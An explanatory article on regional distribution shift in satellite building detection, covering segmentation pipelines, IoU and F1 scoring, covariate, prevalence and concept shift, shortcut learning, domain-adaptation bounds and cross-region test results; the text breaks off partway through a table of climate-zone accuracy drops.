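# Why computer vision models trained on one region's buildings underperform in another

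## What regional distribution shift is and how models find buildings in images

Building detection is the automatic marking of buildings in photographs taken from satellites, aircraft or drones. Computer vision models learn to do this from images in which people have outlined the buildings. Training adjusts the model until its output comes close to those outlines. The images always come from particular places, so a model trained on American suburbs has learned mostly from large, straight-edged roofs that stand well apart. In a village in South Sudan where many families live in round thatched houses a few metres wide, the roofs look much like tree crowns from above. The same model will probably miss some of the houses there and mark some of the trees as buildings.

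Detectors have worked on American buildings for years. *ML Updates for OpenStreetMap* (2024) reports that Microsoft extracted about 124 million building footprints (outlines of buildings seen from above) in the United States in 2018, when OpenStreetMap, the free world map drawn largely by volunteers, had 31 million.

The trouble in the village is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) defines the geographic version as a difference between how locations are distributed over the Earth in the training set and how they are distributed at the time of use. Standard training methods assume that the two distributions match. The source region is where the training images come from, the target region is where the model is used or tested,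 and the regional gap is the fall in accuracy from the source to the target.

A model can score low in the target region because of distribution shift or because buildings there are hard for any model to find. To separate these causes, *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on the same target images, one trained in the source region and one trained in the target region, and expresses the difference as a percentage of the local model's accuracy. If the local model scores 0.80 and the source-trained model scores 0.60, the loss is 25 per cent. Comparing a single model's scores in the two regions is simpler, but it mixes the effect of shift with the difficulty of the target region.

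### From image to footprint

*Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) gives a full description of a typical pipeline, the one behind Google's Open Buildings map of Africa. Newer systems keep the same general order. *UniBuild* (2026), for example, also turns a map of building pixels into separate regions and then into simplified outlines.

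The input is a colour satellite image, cut into tiles. In the Google training set, each tile is 600 by 600 pixels and each pixel is 50 cm across, so a tile shows 300 by 300 metres of ground.

A neural network then gives every pixel a confidence score between 0 and 1 for belonging to a building. Labelling an image pixel by pixel is called segmentation. The network here is a U-Net, a common design in satellite work. Its first half condenses the image into coarser and coarser summaries, and its second half expands them back to full size, so each pixel's score depends on its surroundings as well as its own colour. This network contains everything the system has learned about how buildings look in the source region.

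The program then keeps the pixels that score above a threshold, say 0.5, and discards the rest. It joins kept pixels that share a side into connected regions and treats each region as one building, whose confidence score is the average of its pixels' scores. Two huts whose pixels touch therefore become a single building. To address this, Sirko and colleagues shrank every labelled building by one pixel on each side before training, so that the model would learn to leave a gap, and grew each detected building by one pixel afterwards. They also made errors near the edges of neighbouring buildings count for more during training. This weighting mattered more than anything else they tried. *Mapping Africa's Buildings with Satellite Imagery* (Quinn, 2021) reports that without it, mean average precision (a score that averages precision over different levels of recall, two measures defined below)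 fell by 0.33.

Finally, the program traces the edge of each region and simplifies it into a polygon called the footprint. Google's tracing method produces angular shapes and aligns neighbouring polygons with each other. *UniBuild* uses a similar method that imposes dominant directions on the outline and merges short edges. These rules suit rectangular buildings, but a round hut has no dominant direction, so its footprint will probably be somewhat wrong even where the network has found every pixel of it.

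In *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact of Anti-Poverty Programs*, Huang and colleagues (2021) used another type of network, which proposes whole buildings and gives each a confidence score, to find buildings in Siaya, Kenya. When they raised the threshold for keeping a detection, the remaining detections were right more often, but the model missed more real buildings. At the setting they chose, 80 per cent of the detections were right and the model found 79 per cent of the buildings in 120 annotated images. A threshold that works well in the source region can work badly elsewhere. If a model gives metal roofs 0.9, thatched roofs 0.4 and bare ground near zero, a threshold of 0.5 removes every thatched house, even though the scores distinguish those houses from the ground around them.

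### What 50 cm pixels show of a house

At this resolution, a round hut 4 metres across is eight pixels wide and covers about 50 pixels, while a suburban house of 15 by 10 metres covers 600. Sirko and colleagues mention buildings as small as 6 by 6 pixels and say that structures a few metres across are close to the limit of what can be detected. Small errors affect a larger share of such buildings. If the model misses the outermost ring of pixels, it finds only 16 of the 36 pixels in a 6 by 6 building, but 504 of the 600 in the suburban house.

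In fifty pixels, a thatched hut appears as a roughly round patch of colour, perhaps with a shadow, and its straw and doorway are not visible. *Satellite Imagery Interpretation Guide*, by Al Achkar, Baker and colleagues, is a manual for analysts who count tukuls, the mud-and-thatch houses of East and Central Africa, after attacks on villages. Much of its advice concerns shadows. The peak of a conical roof can throw a shadow onto the roof itself, and overhanging eaves throw another on the ground. Without the peak shadow, a hut may look like any other circular object. The people who labelled Google's training images also used shadows, along with footpaths and clearings, to tell thatched roofs from trees. A model can therefore learn these cues if its training images contain them.

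The hut almost disappears in coarser imagery. *GlobalBuildingMap*, a worldwide map of buildings, has 3-metre pixels, and the hut covers one or two. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, and the hut fills about an eighth of one.

An image taken from straight above shows roofs and almost no walls, so for satellite models "construction materials" mostly means roofing: metal sheet, thatch, tile and concrete. A region's material mix is the share of each. Whether the walls are mud or brick hardly affects the image, except in slanted views, which show the sides of taller buildings. Cameras on vehicles and low-flying drones do capture walls, so wall material directly affects models that use their images.

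Roofs give some indirect information about walls. In *Open-source satellite enumeration to map households* (2015), Kamanga, Renn and colleagues traced roofs in northern Zambia to plan insecticide spraying against malaria, then visited a sample of 125 structures. Houses without thatch, most of them steel-roofed, were about 12 times as likely as thatched ones to have smooth walls. The sample is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 to 54.

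### How to score a detector

Take a scene with ten buildings in which a model draws eight outlines. Before anyone can count successes, a rule has to decide when an outline matches a building. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the area that the two cover together. Say a house measures 10 by 8 metres, and the model's outline has the right size but sits 2 metres too far along the long side. The outlines share 64 square metres and together cover 96:

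IoU = 64 / 96 = 0.67

Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *SpaceNet MVOI*, follow a common convention and accept a match when IoU exceeds 0.5, so this outline passes. Suppose that six of the eight outlines pass, while the other two enclose a tree and a rock. Four real buildings then have no match. Precision is the share of detections that are right, recall is the share of real buildings found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

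Precision = 6 / 8 = 0.75

Recall = 6 / 10 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The matching rule penalises position errors more heavily on small buildings. If the outline of a 4 by 4 metre hut shifts by the same 2 metres, the shared area is 8 square metres out of 24, an IoU of 0.33. The hut now counts as missed and its outline as a false detection, even though the model found something there. Sirko and colleagues note that imperfect terrain correction of the source images can put footprints a few metres from their true positions. Some of the regional gap in places with small houses may therefore come from the scoring rather than from poorer detection.

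Studies also differ in what they count. Weir and colleagues count whole buildings, as in the scene above. In *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026) count pixels and compute a single IoU for all building pixels in a test area. These scores are not comparable. IoU and F1 are not directly comparable either, because IoU is lower for any imperfect result. For the same August images around Warsaw, *Toward Seasonal Guidelines* reports a median IoU of 0.427 and a median F1 of 0.598.

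### What differs from one region to another

Places differ in more than their roofing. *GeoAI-based post-segmentation quality validation of building footprints via spatial feature engineering* (2026) lists differences in size, shape, roof structure, construction materials and spatial arrangement. *FOTBCD* (2026), which presents a dataset of building changes in France, attributes poor performance in new areas to architecture, urban density, land cover, terrain and imaging conditions, and does not list materials separately. Geographic distance is a weak proxy for these differences. When Zhang and colleagues tried to predict how much accuracy image and text classifiers would lose between countries, it did worse than measures based on what the places look like.

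Roof material sets the colour, brightness and texture of the patch the model has to recognise, but its effect on detection depends on the surrounding ground. Around Timbuktu, in Mali, Sirko and colleagues found detection difficult because the roofs hardly stood out from the sand. A roof of the same colour would be much easier to detect in a green field. Tree canopy hides buildings altogether. *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys* lists deserts, mountains and snow as terrain where settlement maps tend to be less accurate.

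Shape, size and spacing can vary even where the material stays the same. According to Al Achkar and colleagues, in Unity state, South Sudan, the Nuer build mainly square tukuls and the Dinka, in the counties to the north, build mainly round ones. In dense settlements the gaps between roofs may be too narrow to see. The Google labellers had a "dense building" class for places where they could not tell where one building ended.

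The camera's viewing angle can also differ between regions. Weir and colleagues used 27 views of the same part of Atlanta, all taken by one satellite within five minutes, so the buildings, season and sunlight were the same. Their best model scored an F1 of 0.62 on views within 25 degrees of vertical but only 0.22 on views slanted by 40 degrees or more, even though its training set included every angle. Slanted images also have coarser pixels, but that explains little of the drop, because a version trained at the coarsest pixel size still scored 0.59 on the near-vertical views. In a comparison of two countries, a drop caused by viewing angle alone could therefore be mistaken for an effect of unfamiliar architecture.

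Season can have the same effect. Romaszewski and colleagues selected one model for each calendar month, all trained on the same area around Warsaw, and tested each on images from every month. The May to August models scored median IoUs of 0.39 to 0.44 on one another's images. The December model scored 0.09 to 0.13 on nearly all other months. It also scored only 0.17 on December images, half of which contained snow, so that season's images were poor training data to begin with. The images had 10-metre pixels, so the drops may be different in size with sharper imagery.

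Labelling rules also differ between regions, which shifts the labels rather than the images. Kamanga's mappers left out roofs under 9 square metres, which they took for latrines or granaries. The official Polish database that Romaszewski and colleagues used leaves out most buildings under 40 square metres. A hut 5 metres across covers about 20 square metres, so it counts as a building under the Zambian rule but, if it stands alone, usually not under the Polish one. A model trained on Polish labels would learn to ignore such a hut, and a test against Zambian labels would count that as an error. Some labels are also guesses. In *Beginner question*, a thread on the OpenStreetMap forum, a volunteer mapping the area around Lake Chad could not tell round huts from brush and chose to mark too many buildings rather than too few. One reply warned that such errors could persist for decades in areas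 without local mappers.

These differences tend to occur together. In the Zambian sample, the median thatched house had 52 square metres of wall to spray and the median house with another type of roof had 188, so thatched houses tended to be smaller. A model that does badly on such houses may be failing because of the thatch, the size or both. Most building datasets can't be used to find out which, because, as *Nacala-Roof-Material* (2024) points out, they do not record the type of roof.

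## Theory: how a change in the mix of buildings lowers accuracy

A detector's confidence score estimates a probability, the chance that an image patch x shows a building (y = 1) and not empty ground (y = 0). Let p(x) stand for how often each appearance turns up in a region, p(y) for how common buildings are, p(y | x) for the chance that a patch with appearance x holds a building, and p(x | y) for the range of appearances that buildings, or empty ground, have there. The frequency of an appearance together with a label then breaks down in two ways:

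p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x) = p(x | y) × p(y)

A move to another region can change any of these factors, and the remedy depends on which one has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the new region contains different-looking patches, but each patch means what it meant before. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, defines it this way:

p_source(x) ≠ p_target(x), while p_source(y | x) = p_target(y | x)

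A new region may, for example, have more thatch or redder soil than the training region. The correct label for a given patch is the same in both regions, but the model can still fail because its training data included too few patches like these for it to learn to label them well.

In prevalence shift, also known as label shift, buildings become more or less common but look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the definition:

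p_source(y) ≠ p_target(y), while p_source(x | y) = p_target(x | y)

The motivating example comes from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. The equivalent in mapping is a move from a town to farmland where houses are rarer but look like those in town.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same appearance gets a different label. Labelling rules can cause this. A lone hut 5 metres across counts as a building under the Zambian mapping rule described earlier, but usually not under the Polish one. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns to copy how the annotators drew rather than the object's true shape. They were writing about tumours in brain scans, but people also outline roofs by hand.

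Concept shift can also come from information missing from the input. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, constructed a case from American census data. Their model predicted whether people had jobs, and its accuracy fell from 70 per cent in West Virginia, where it was trained, to 61 per cent in Maryland. Most of the drop came from a difference in how people's recorded traits related to their employment, which arose because the model had no information on education. With education added, a model trained in West Virginia reached 70 per cent in Maryland. A satellite image with 50 cm pixels may not show the texture of straw, so a round brown patch eight pixels wide might usually be a tree crown in one region and a thatched house in another. With sharper images, the only remaining problem might be that the houses look unlike those in the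 training data, which is easier to fix.

### Changing the material mix

The following numbers are invented. A model finds 92 per cent of metal-roofed buildings and 40 per cent of thatched ones. In the source region 95 per cent of buildings have metal roofs and 5 per cent have thatch. In the target region the shares are 30 and 70 per cent. Overall recall is the average of the two recalls, weighted by the material mix:

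Source: 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.894

Target: 0.30 × 0.92 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.556

The model recognises each kind of roof as well as it did in the source region. Its weakness on thatch already existed there but barely lowered the score. Raising recall on thatch from 0.40 to 0.92 would increase the source region's score by only 0.026, compared with 0.364 in the target region. Training that minimises average error on source images also does little to correct the weakness, because getting thatch right barely reduces that average.

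Now suppose that the target region's thatched houses are also harder to find, perhaps because they are smaller or closer in colour to the ground, and the model finds only 30 per cent of them:

Target: 0.30 × 0.92 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.486

The total fall is 0.894 − 0.486 = 0.408. The change in the mix of buildings accounts for 0.338 of it, and the changed appearance of thatch accounts for the other 0.070.

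This split depends on the order of the calculation. The version above changes the mix first and recall second, as *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) does in its general formula for dividing a drop in performance. If recall on thatch falls first, while thatch is still 5 per cent of buildings, the loss from appearance is only 0.005 and the loss from the mix is 0.403. Cai and colleagues compare the two regions on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both. In this example, their formula gives a shared mix of 83 per cent metal and 17 per cent thatch, and a loss from appearance of 0.017. All three results are correct, but the 0.070 loss from appearance in the version above is probably the most useful to someone mapping the target region, because recall there would rise by that amount if local thatch were as easy to find as the source region's.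 All three calculations require a record of each test building's roof type.

If the mix of buildings is the main problem, one remedy is to reweight the training data to resemble the target region. Each thatched building would count 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 times and each metal one 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.32 times. But with 1,000 training buildings, only 50 are thatched, and counting each of them 14 times adds no new examples. The reweighted set is equivalent to about 101 equally weighted buildings by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights).

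Reweighting also requires that the training data contain some thatch. Cai and colleagues tested this with employment data that had too many people aged 25 or under. In one version, the data included some older people but too few, and reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 per cent. In the other, nobody was over 25, so there were no older people to reweight. Fitting a new model on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. A training set with no thatched houses is like the second version. It also creates a problem for the theory, because p_source(y | x) is undefined for an appearance that never occurs in the source region. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes this point about the standard definition of concept shift and proposes a replacement that analysts can estimate from limited data.

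### When buildings become rarer

A second invented example concerns prevalence. In the source region 20 per cent of patches hold a building. The model gives a certain patch a score of 0.8, and its scores are accurate there, so 80 per cent of patches with this score do hold one. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is:

odds after seeing the patch = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often this appearance occurs among building patches than among empty ones. The odds that a patch contains a building are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 before taking its appearance into account and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 after, so the likelihood ratio is 4 / 0.25 = 16.

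In the target region only 1 per cent of patches hold a building, but buildings and ground look the same as in the source region. The likelihood ratio is therefore still 16, while the odds of a building before seeing the patch are 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101. The odds after seeing it are 0.0101 × 16 = 0.162, a probability of 0.162 / 1.162, or about 0.14. The network still outputs 0.8, because it computes its score from the patch and the patch looks the same.

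A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a different probability of a building in each region. In the source region, a patch that just passes a threshold of 0.5 has a 50 per cent chance of holding a building. In the target region, a patch with the same score has a chance of about 4 per cent. Keeping only patches that are more likely than not to hold a building there would require a threshold of about 0.96.

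The effect on the map is large. Suppose that at its threshold the model keeps 90 per cent of building patches and 5 per cent of empty ones, and that it processes 10,000 patches in each region:

| | Source (20% buildings) | Target (1% buildings) |
|---|---|---|
| Building patches | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct detections | 1,800 | 90 |
| False detections | 400 | 495 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
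| F1 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The model tells buildings from ground equally well in both regions. But empty patches outnumber building patches 99 to 1 in the target region, so a 5 per cent error rate on empty patches produces about five false detections for every building patch. When the model moves in the other direction, from sparse countryside to a dense town, its scores are too low instead, and a fixed threshold discards real buildings.

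Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured such effects on 30 medical image tasks. They tested each model on balanced data and then on data where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The models' confidence scores became less accurate as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the balanced data no longer suited the new data. Without correction, a model's F1 on the new data differed from its original F1 by as much as 0.46. The same arithmetic applies to buildings, and an imbalance of 99 to 1 is much greater than any they tested.

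Prevalence shift is the easiest of the three to correct, because the correction needs only an estimate of how common buildings are. Godau and colleagues adjusted the scores with such estimates, and the average cost of the models' wrong decisions fell by 25 per cent. Lipton and colleagues showed how to get the estimate from the model's own output, without any labels from the target region. In the example above, the model keeps 585 of 10,000 target patches, or 5.85 per cent. If q is the unknown share of building patches, then:

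0.90 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q) = 0.0585

which gives q = 0.01, the correct answer. The method works with inaccurate models too, provided that their error rates are the same in both regions. A change in roofing breaks this condition. Say that 20 per cent of target patches hold buildings but the model now finds only half of them. It keeps 14 per cent of all patches, and the same equation puts the share of building patches at about 11 per cent. The correction would then lower the scores in a region where the model was already missing half the buildings.

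The correction may also not suit building data. Godau and colleagues require that the label cause the image, as a disease causes a mark on a scan. Labels from a land survey seem to meet this condition, because a house causes its own image. Hand-drawn outlines are different, because the annotator draws them from the image. Castro and colleagues argue that when people derive labels from images, extra images without labels should in theory teach a segmentation model little. This counts against self-training (training a model on labels that an earlier model produced), though they allow that it may still help in practice, for instance by making an imperfect model less erratic.

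### Cues that work in only one region

The examples so far treat a model's recall on thatch as given. One possible reason for low recall is that the network never learned a general concept of a building, only a rule that works on images like the training images and fails on others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut.

Researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules fitted the training images (shape, position and the number of white pixels), and no test with the same layout could have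 shown which one the network was using.

In an American suburb, a detector might learn that buildings have straight edges, cast sharp shadows and stand at the end of a driveway. These cues are reliable there, so the model scores well on held-out tiles from the same suburbs. In a village of round huts joined by footpaths, the straight edges and driveways are missing. These three cues are plausible examples, but experiments are needed to determine which cues a particular detector relies on.

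Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case closer to the regional problem. A model detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and then relied on how common pneumonia was there. A building detector could do something similar with soil colour if red soil in its training images mostly came from densely built districts. Larger datasets do not reliably remove such cues. Geirhos and colleagues also report that standard networks relied heavily on texture and largely ignored overall shape, which would hurt a detector trained on sheet-metal buildings and applied to straw ones.

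When a network relies on a shortcut, the same change between regions can be a different kind of shift for the network than for a person. A person labels a thatched house the same way in either region, so for the person only the appearance has changed. For a network that relies on driveways, the relation between driveways and the correct label has changed, which is concept shift.

A network's confidence can stay high when its cues fail, because of the way it computes the score. The last step usually adds up the evidence from each cue and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. As an invented example, let straight edges add 3, a shadow 2 and a driveway 2, with a constant of −3:

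score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A suburban house with all three cues has a total of 4 and a score of 0.98. A walled animal pen has straight edges and a shadow but no driveway, so its total is 2 and its score is 0.88, and the model marks it as a building. A round hut has only a shadow, so its total is −1 and its score is 0.27, and the model treats it as probably empty ground. The calculation does not measure how different an image is from those in the training set, so if the pen's walls are twice as sharp as any edge in the suburb and add 6 instead of 3, the score rises to 0.99. A user who looks only at the scores would see a confident detection and could not tell that it was wrong.

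### A limit on the error in a new region

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a model can do after a move. For a model h that sorts patches into building and not building:

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ

Error is the share of patches that the model labels wrongly. The divergence d measures how different the two regions' images are for models of a given type. Take any two models of that type and count how often they disagree with each other in the source region and in the target region. The quantity ½ d is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair of models produces. The last term, λ, is the error of the best single model for both regions, with its source error and its target error added together. (A further term, left out here, allows for estimating d from a limited number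 of images.)

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. In the target region, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than in the source region, where it is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Combining these three bounds gives the limit.

Suppose the source error is 0.05, ½ d is 0.40 and λ is 0.10. The target error is then at most 0.55, while guessing by coin toss would give 0.50. This limit is consistent with a true error of 0.06 or 0.50. Ben-David and colleagues ran experiments in which a model classified product reviews as positive or negative, and wrote that their plotted limits were not meant as numerical stand-ins for the true error. For two of the product types, the distance term alone was well above ½.

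The term λ causes the most trouble because nobody can measure it without labels from the target region. As Ben-David and colleagues remark, anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a source model. Ignoring λ is not safe either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that a model may fail to transfer even when the divergence is zero. Suppose that 10 per cent of patches in each region show identical small huts, which count as buildings in one region but not in the other. Any model will misclassify these patches in one of the two regions, so λ is at least 0.10.

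Attempts to reduce d can increase other sources of error. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, a method that trains a network so that its internal features look alike in the source and target data. They used satellite images labelled by land use, with training images from before 2013, target images from 2016 onwards and a different balance of world regions in each set. DANN reduced the loss from unfamiliar features, but the relation between features and labels then differed more between the two sets, and DANN performed no better on the target images than ordinary training.

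Limits of this general kind are also hard to compute for neural networks. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 published limits and reports that none of the papers behind them computed its limit in full. Finding d means searching all pairs of networks, which is not feasible, and a partial search gives a value that may be too low to guarantee anything. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four of the more workable limits on images of digits and on chest X-rays. All four came out above 1, which made them uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Some became useful after they used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation, but only under favourable conditions. One of these was the assumption that every kind of target image also occurs in the source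 data, which is false when the target region has thatched roofs and the model has never seen thatch.

The theory is more useful for ranking regions. In the experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues estimated divergence by training a simple classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another. The easier the two types were to tell apart, the more errors a model trained on one made on the other.

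### Measuring the distance between regions

Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to geography in April 2026. Their distance, GeoSpOT, uses optimal transport, a method for finding how to turn one collection into another with the least total change. Suppose the source region has images A and B and the target region has images 1 and 2. If A differs from 1 by 0.1 and B differs from 2 by 0.4, that pairing has an average difference of 0.25. If A differs from 2 by 0.6 and B differs from 1 by 0.3, the other pairing averages 0.45. The distance between the regions is the smaller average, 0.25. With thousands of images, a computer solves the same problem approximately.

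The cost of matching two images combines how different they look and how different their locations are:

cost = w × (difference in features) + (1 − w) × (difference in location)

The features are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from each image or text. For location, Zhang and colleagues tried geographic distance and the output of location encoders, which are models that turn a latitude and longitude into numbers describing the place. One of these encoders, GeoCLIP, was trained on photographs from Flickr. With w = 0, the method needs only coordinates.

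They tested the distance on Flickr photographs, Flickr captions, satellite images of 62 types of land use and buildings in 25 countries, and GeoDE, a set of photographs of common objects. For each pair of countries, they compared the distance with the percentage of accuracy lost by training in one and testing in the other. The table below gives the strength of the rank correlation between distance and loss, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. For the satellite images, it also gives R², the share of the variation in loss that a straight-line fit to distance accounts for.

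| Distance based on | Satellite images | Satellite images, R² | Flickr photos | Flickr captions | GeoDE objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic distance | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Image or text features | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP location | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Features and GeoCLIP, equally weighted | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The satellite figures are the closest to building detection. GeoCLIP did best on them even though it used no satellite images, but it still left 59 per cent of the variation unexplained. It is accurate enough to suggest which of several countries a model is likely to handle better, but not accurate enough to predict the model's score in any one of them. The models in this test gave each image a single label instead of outlining buildings, so the figures may differ for footprints. The test covered the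 25 countries with the most training images, which leaves out many of the places where local data are scarcest.

GeoSpOT uses no labels, so it shares a limitation with d. If two regions look the same but annotators label different things as buildings in each, the distance between the regions will be small and the model will still do badly.

Such distances can also help choose training data. Zhang and colleagues limited the training data to 2,000 Flickr photographs and picked source countries for models to be used in China, Brazil and the United States. Countries chosen with GeoSpOT gave better models than countries chosen at random. For Brazil, the GeoCLIP version selected Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal. Adding more source countries helped for China, made little difference for Brazil and lowered accuracy for the United States, where the closest match was Canada.

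## Controlled tests: training in one place and testing in another

Distances between image collections can suggest where a model will struggle, but measuring how badly it does there requires a held-out region test. Researchers train the model on images from one or more places and score it in a place that supplied no training images. The meaning of the score depends on what they compare it with and on anything else that changed along with the place, such as the satellite or the people who drew the labels.

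### Two baselines

The two possible baselines are the model's own score at home, in the source region, and the score that a local model, trained in the target region, gets on the same target images. Let S→T stand for the score of a model trained in the source region and tested in the target region, and let S→S and T→T stand for the scores of the two models at home. Then:

(S→S) − (S→T) = [(S→S) − (T→T)] + [(T→T) − (S→T)]

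The left side is the drop from the model's score in the region where it was trained. The first bracket is the part of the drop that occurs because the target region is harder, even for a model trained there, and it can account for the whole drop. The second bracket is the part that occurs because the model was trained in a different region.

Weir and colleagues tested models across viewing angles, rather than regions, using images of Atlanta. A model trained only on views within 25 degrees of vertical had an F1 of 0.59 on such views and 0.32 on views slanted by 25 to 40 degrees. A model trained on the slanted views scored 0.44 on them. Of the first model's 0.27 drop, 0.15 therefore reflects the difficulty of slanted views and 0.12 the lack of training on them. Attributing the whole drop to unfamiliar views would overstate their effect by more than a factor of two.

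Weir and colleagues express the second comparison as a ratio, the F1 of the model from elsewhere divided by that of the local model. Here it is 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73. The percentage loss that Zhang and colleagues use for countries is one minus this ratio. Such ratios can make a weak model look better than it is. Averaged over the changes of angle, a general-purpose network called Mask R-CNN kept 0.78 of the local score, while TernausNet, chosen because it suits overhead images, kept only 0.42. But when trained on all angles, Mask R-CNN was the worse detector, with an average F1 of 0.29 against 0.43 for TernausNet, so its score had less room to fall.

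The local baseline can also mislead. A local model trained on few examples scores low, which makes the target region look harder than it is and the performance drop caused by regional shift look smaller. The opposite can happen when the local model's test tiles lie next to its training tiles, because it may have trained on houses from the same development as those in the test. It would then do less well in another town of the same region.

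### Las Vegas, Atlanta and Khartoum

In 2019 Weir and colleagues also tested their Atlanta model on Las Vegas, and they trained a second TernausNet on Las Vegas and tested it on Atlanta. The table gives F1 scores for whole buildings. The tests on Atlanta used near-vertical images.

| Trained on | Tested on Atlanta | Tested on Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Las Vegas | 0.00 | 0.62 |

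The model trained on Atlanta scored 0.67 lower in Las Vegas than in Atlanta, and 0.61 lower than a model trained on Las Vegas. The two gaps are similar because neither city was especially hard for a model trained there. Training on all 27 viewing angles evidently did not prepare the Atlanta model for another city.

The images differ in more than the city, though. The WorldView-2 satellite photographed Atlanta on a single December day in 2009, with pixels of 46 cm at best. The Las Vegas images come from WorldView-3 and have pixels of about 30 cm. Weir and colleagues matched the brightness values and the order of the colour channels, but don't mention matching pixel size. They had resampled the Atlanta images to 50 cm, so a house 15 metres across would span 30 pixels there and about 50 in Las Vegas images at their original resolution. A model trained on houses at the Atlanta scale might well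 fail on houses at the Las Vegas scale.

Two other features of the test may have made the result more extreme. TernausNet started from scratch rather than from a network already trained on other images, which probably made it more dependent on the details of one city. The scoring rule also gives no credit for an outline with an IoU of 0.5 or less, so the model could have an F1 of 0.01 even if some of its rejected outlines partly overlapped buildings. It is therefore unknown how much of the drop came from the change of city. But the drop occurred between two American cities, so a detector can fail in a new place even when the buildings there aren't made of thatch or mud.

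*Detecting Roads from Satellite Imagery in the Developing World* (Nachmany and Alemohammad, 2019) compared a road-detection model trained in Las Vegas with one trained in Khartoum, Sudan. Both models used WorldView-3 images, the same network and the same learning rate. The Las Vegas model failed badly on four example scenes from Khartoum, missing even a regular street grid that the Khartoum model traced almost perfectly. Las Vegas has plenty of straight streets, so the layout is unlikely to explain that failure. Three of the scenes have unpaved roads, and the light and colours also differ from those in Las Vegas. A dirt road on bare ground is hard to detect for much the same reason as a roof the colour of the surrounding sand.

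Nachmany and Alemohammad give no score for the Las Vegas model in Khartoum, so the evidence consists of four pictures. The local model's F1 for roads was 0.719. The paper also reports figures from an earlier road-mapping contest, which show that Khartoum is difficult in itself. The winner's single system for all the contest's cities scored 0.80 in Las Vegas but 0.61 in Khartoum, on a measure that compares routes through the predicted and true road networks. Khartoum's dirt roads were hard to detect and easy to confuse with dirt paths. Someone who compared the Las Vegas model's performance in Khartoum only with its score in Las Vegas would have attributed this difficulty to distribution shift.

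### Climate zones, floods and hurricanes

In 2025, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli ran a much larger set of tests, training around 100 models for *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*. They built three collections of images. For the first, they took images from xView, a worldwide dataset with 30 cm pixels, and sorted them by coordinates into tropical, arid and temperate climate zones. They kept only the 16 of xView's 60 object types that had enough examples in every zone. To keep the mix of objects similar in the training and test sets, they used a program that took each object type in turn and picked the image with the most examples of it. The program assigned three rounds of picks to training, one to validation and one to testing, then repeated the sequence.

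The other two collections use images from xBD, a dataset of buildings in disasters. One compares floods in the United States and India, and the other compares four hurricanes in North America. In both, the detector must find each building and also decide whether it is damaged.

Al-Emadi and colleagues tested six detectors: two older designs (Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN), two newer ones (TOOD and DINO), and two that build on models trained on images and text together (Grounding DINO and GLIP). They scored each detector by mean average precision out of 100, averaged over IoU matching thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The table shows the percentage by which a shift lowered the score, as a range across the six detectors. For the last column, each detector trained on all the other zones or hurricanes combined.

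| Zone or event | Drop, one training source | Drop, several training sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 36–49% | 24–39% |
| Arid zone | 7–25% | 6–19% |
| Temperate zone | 41–56% | 29–47% |
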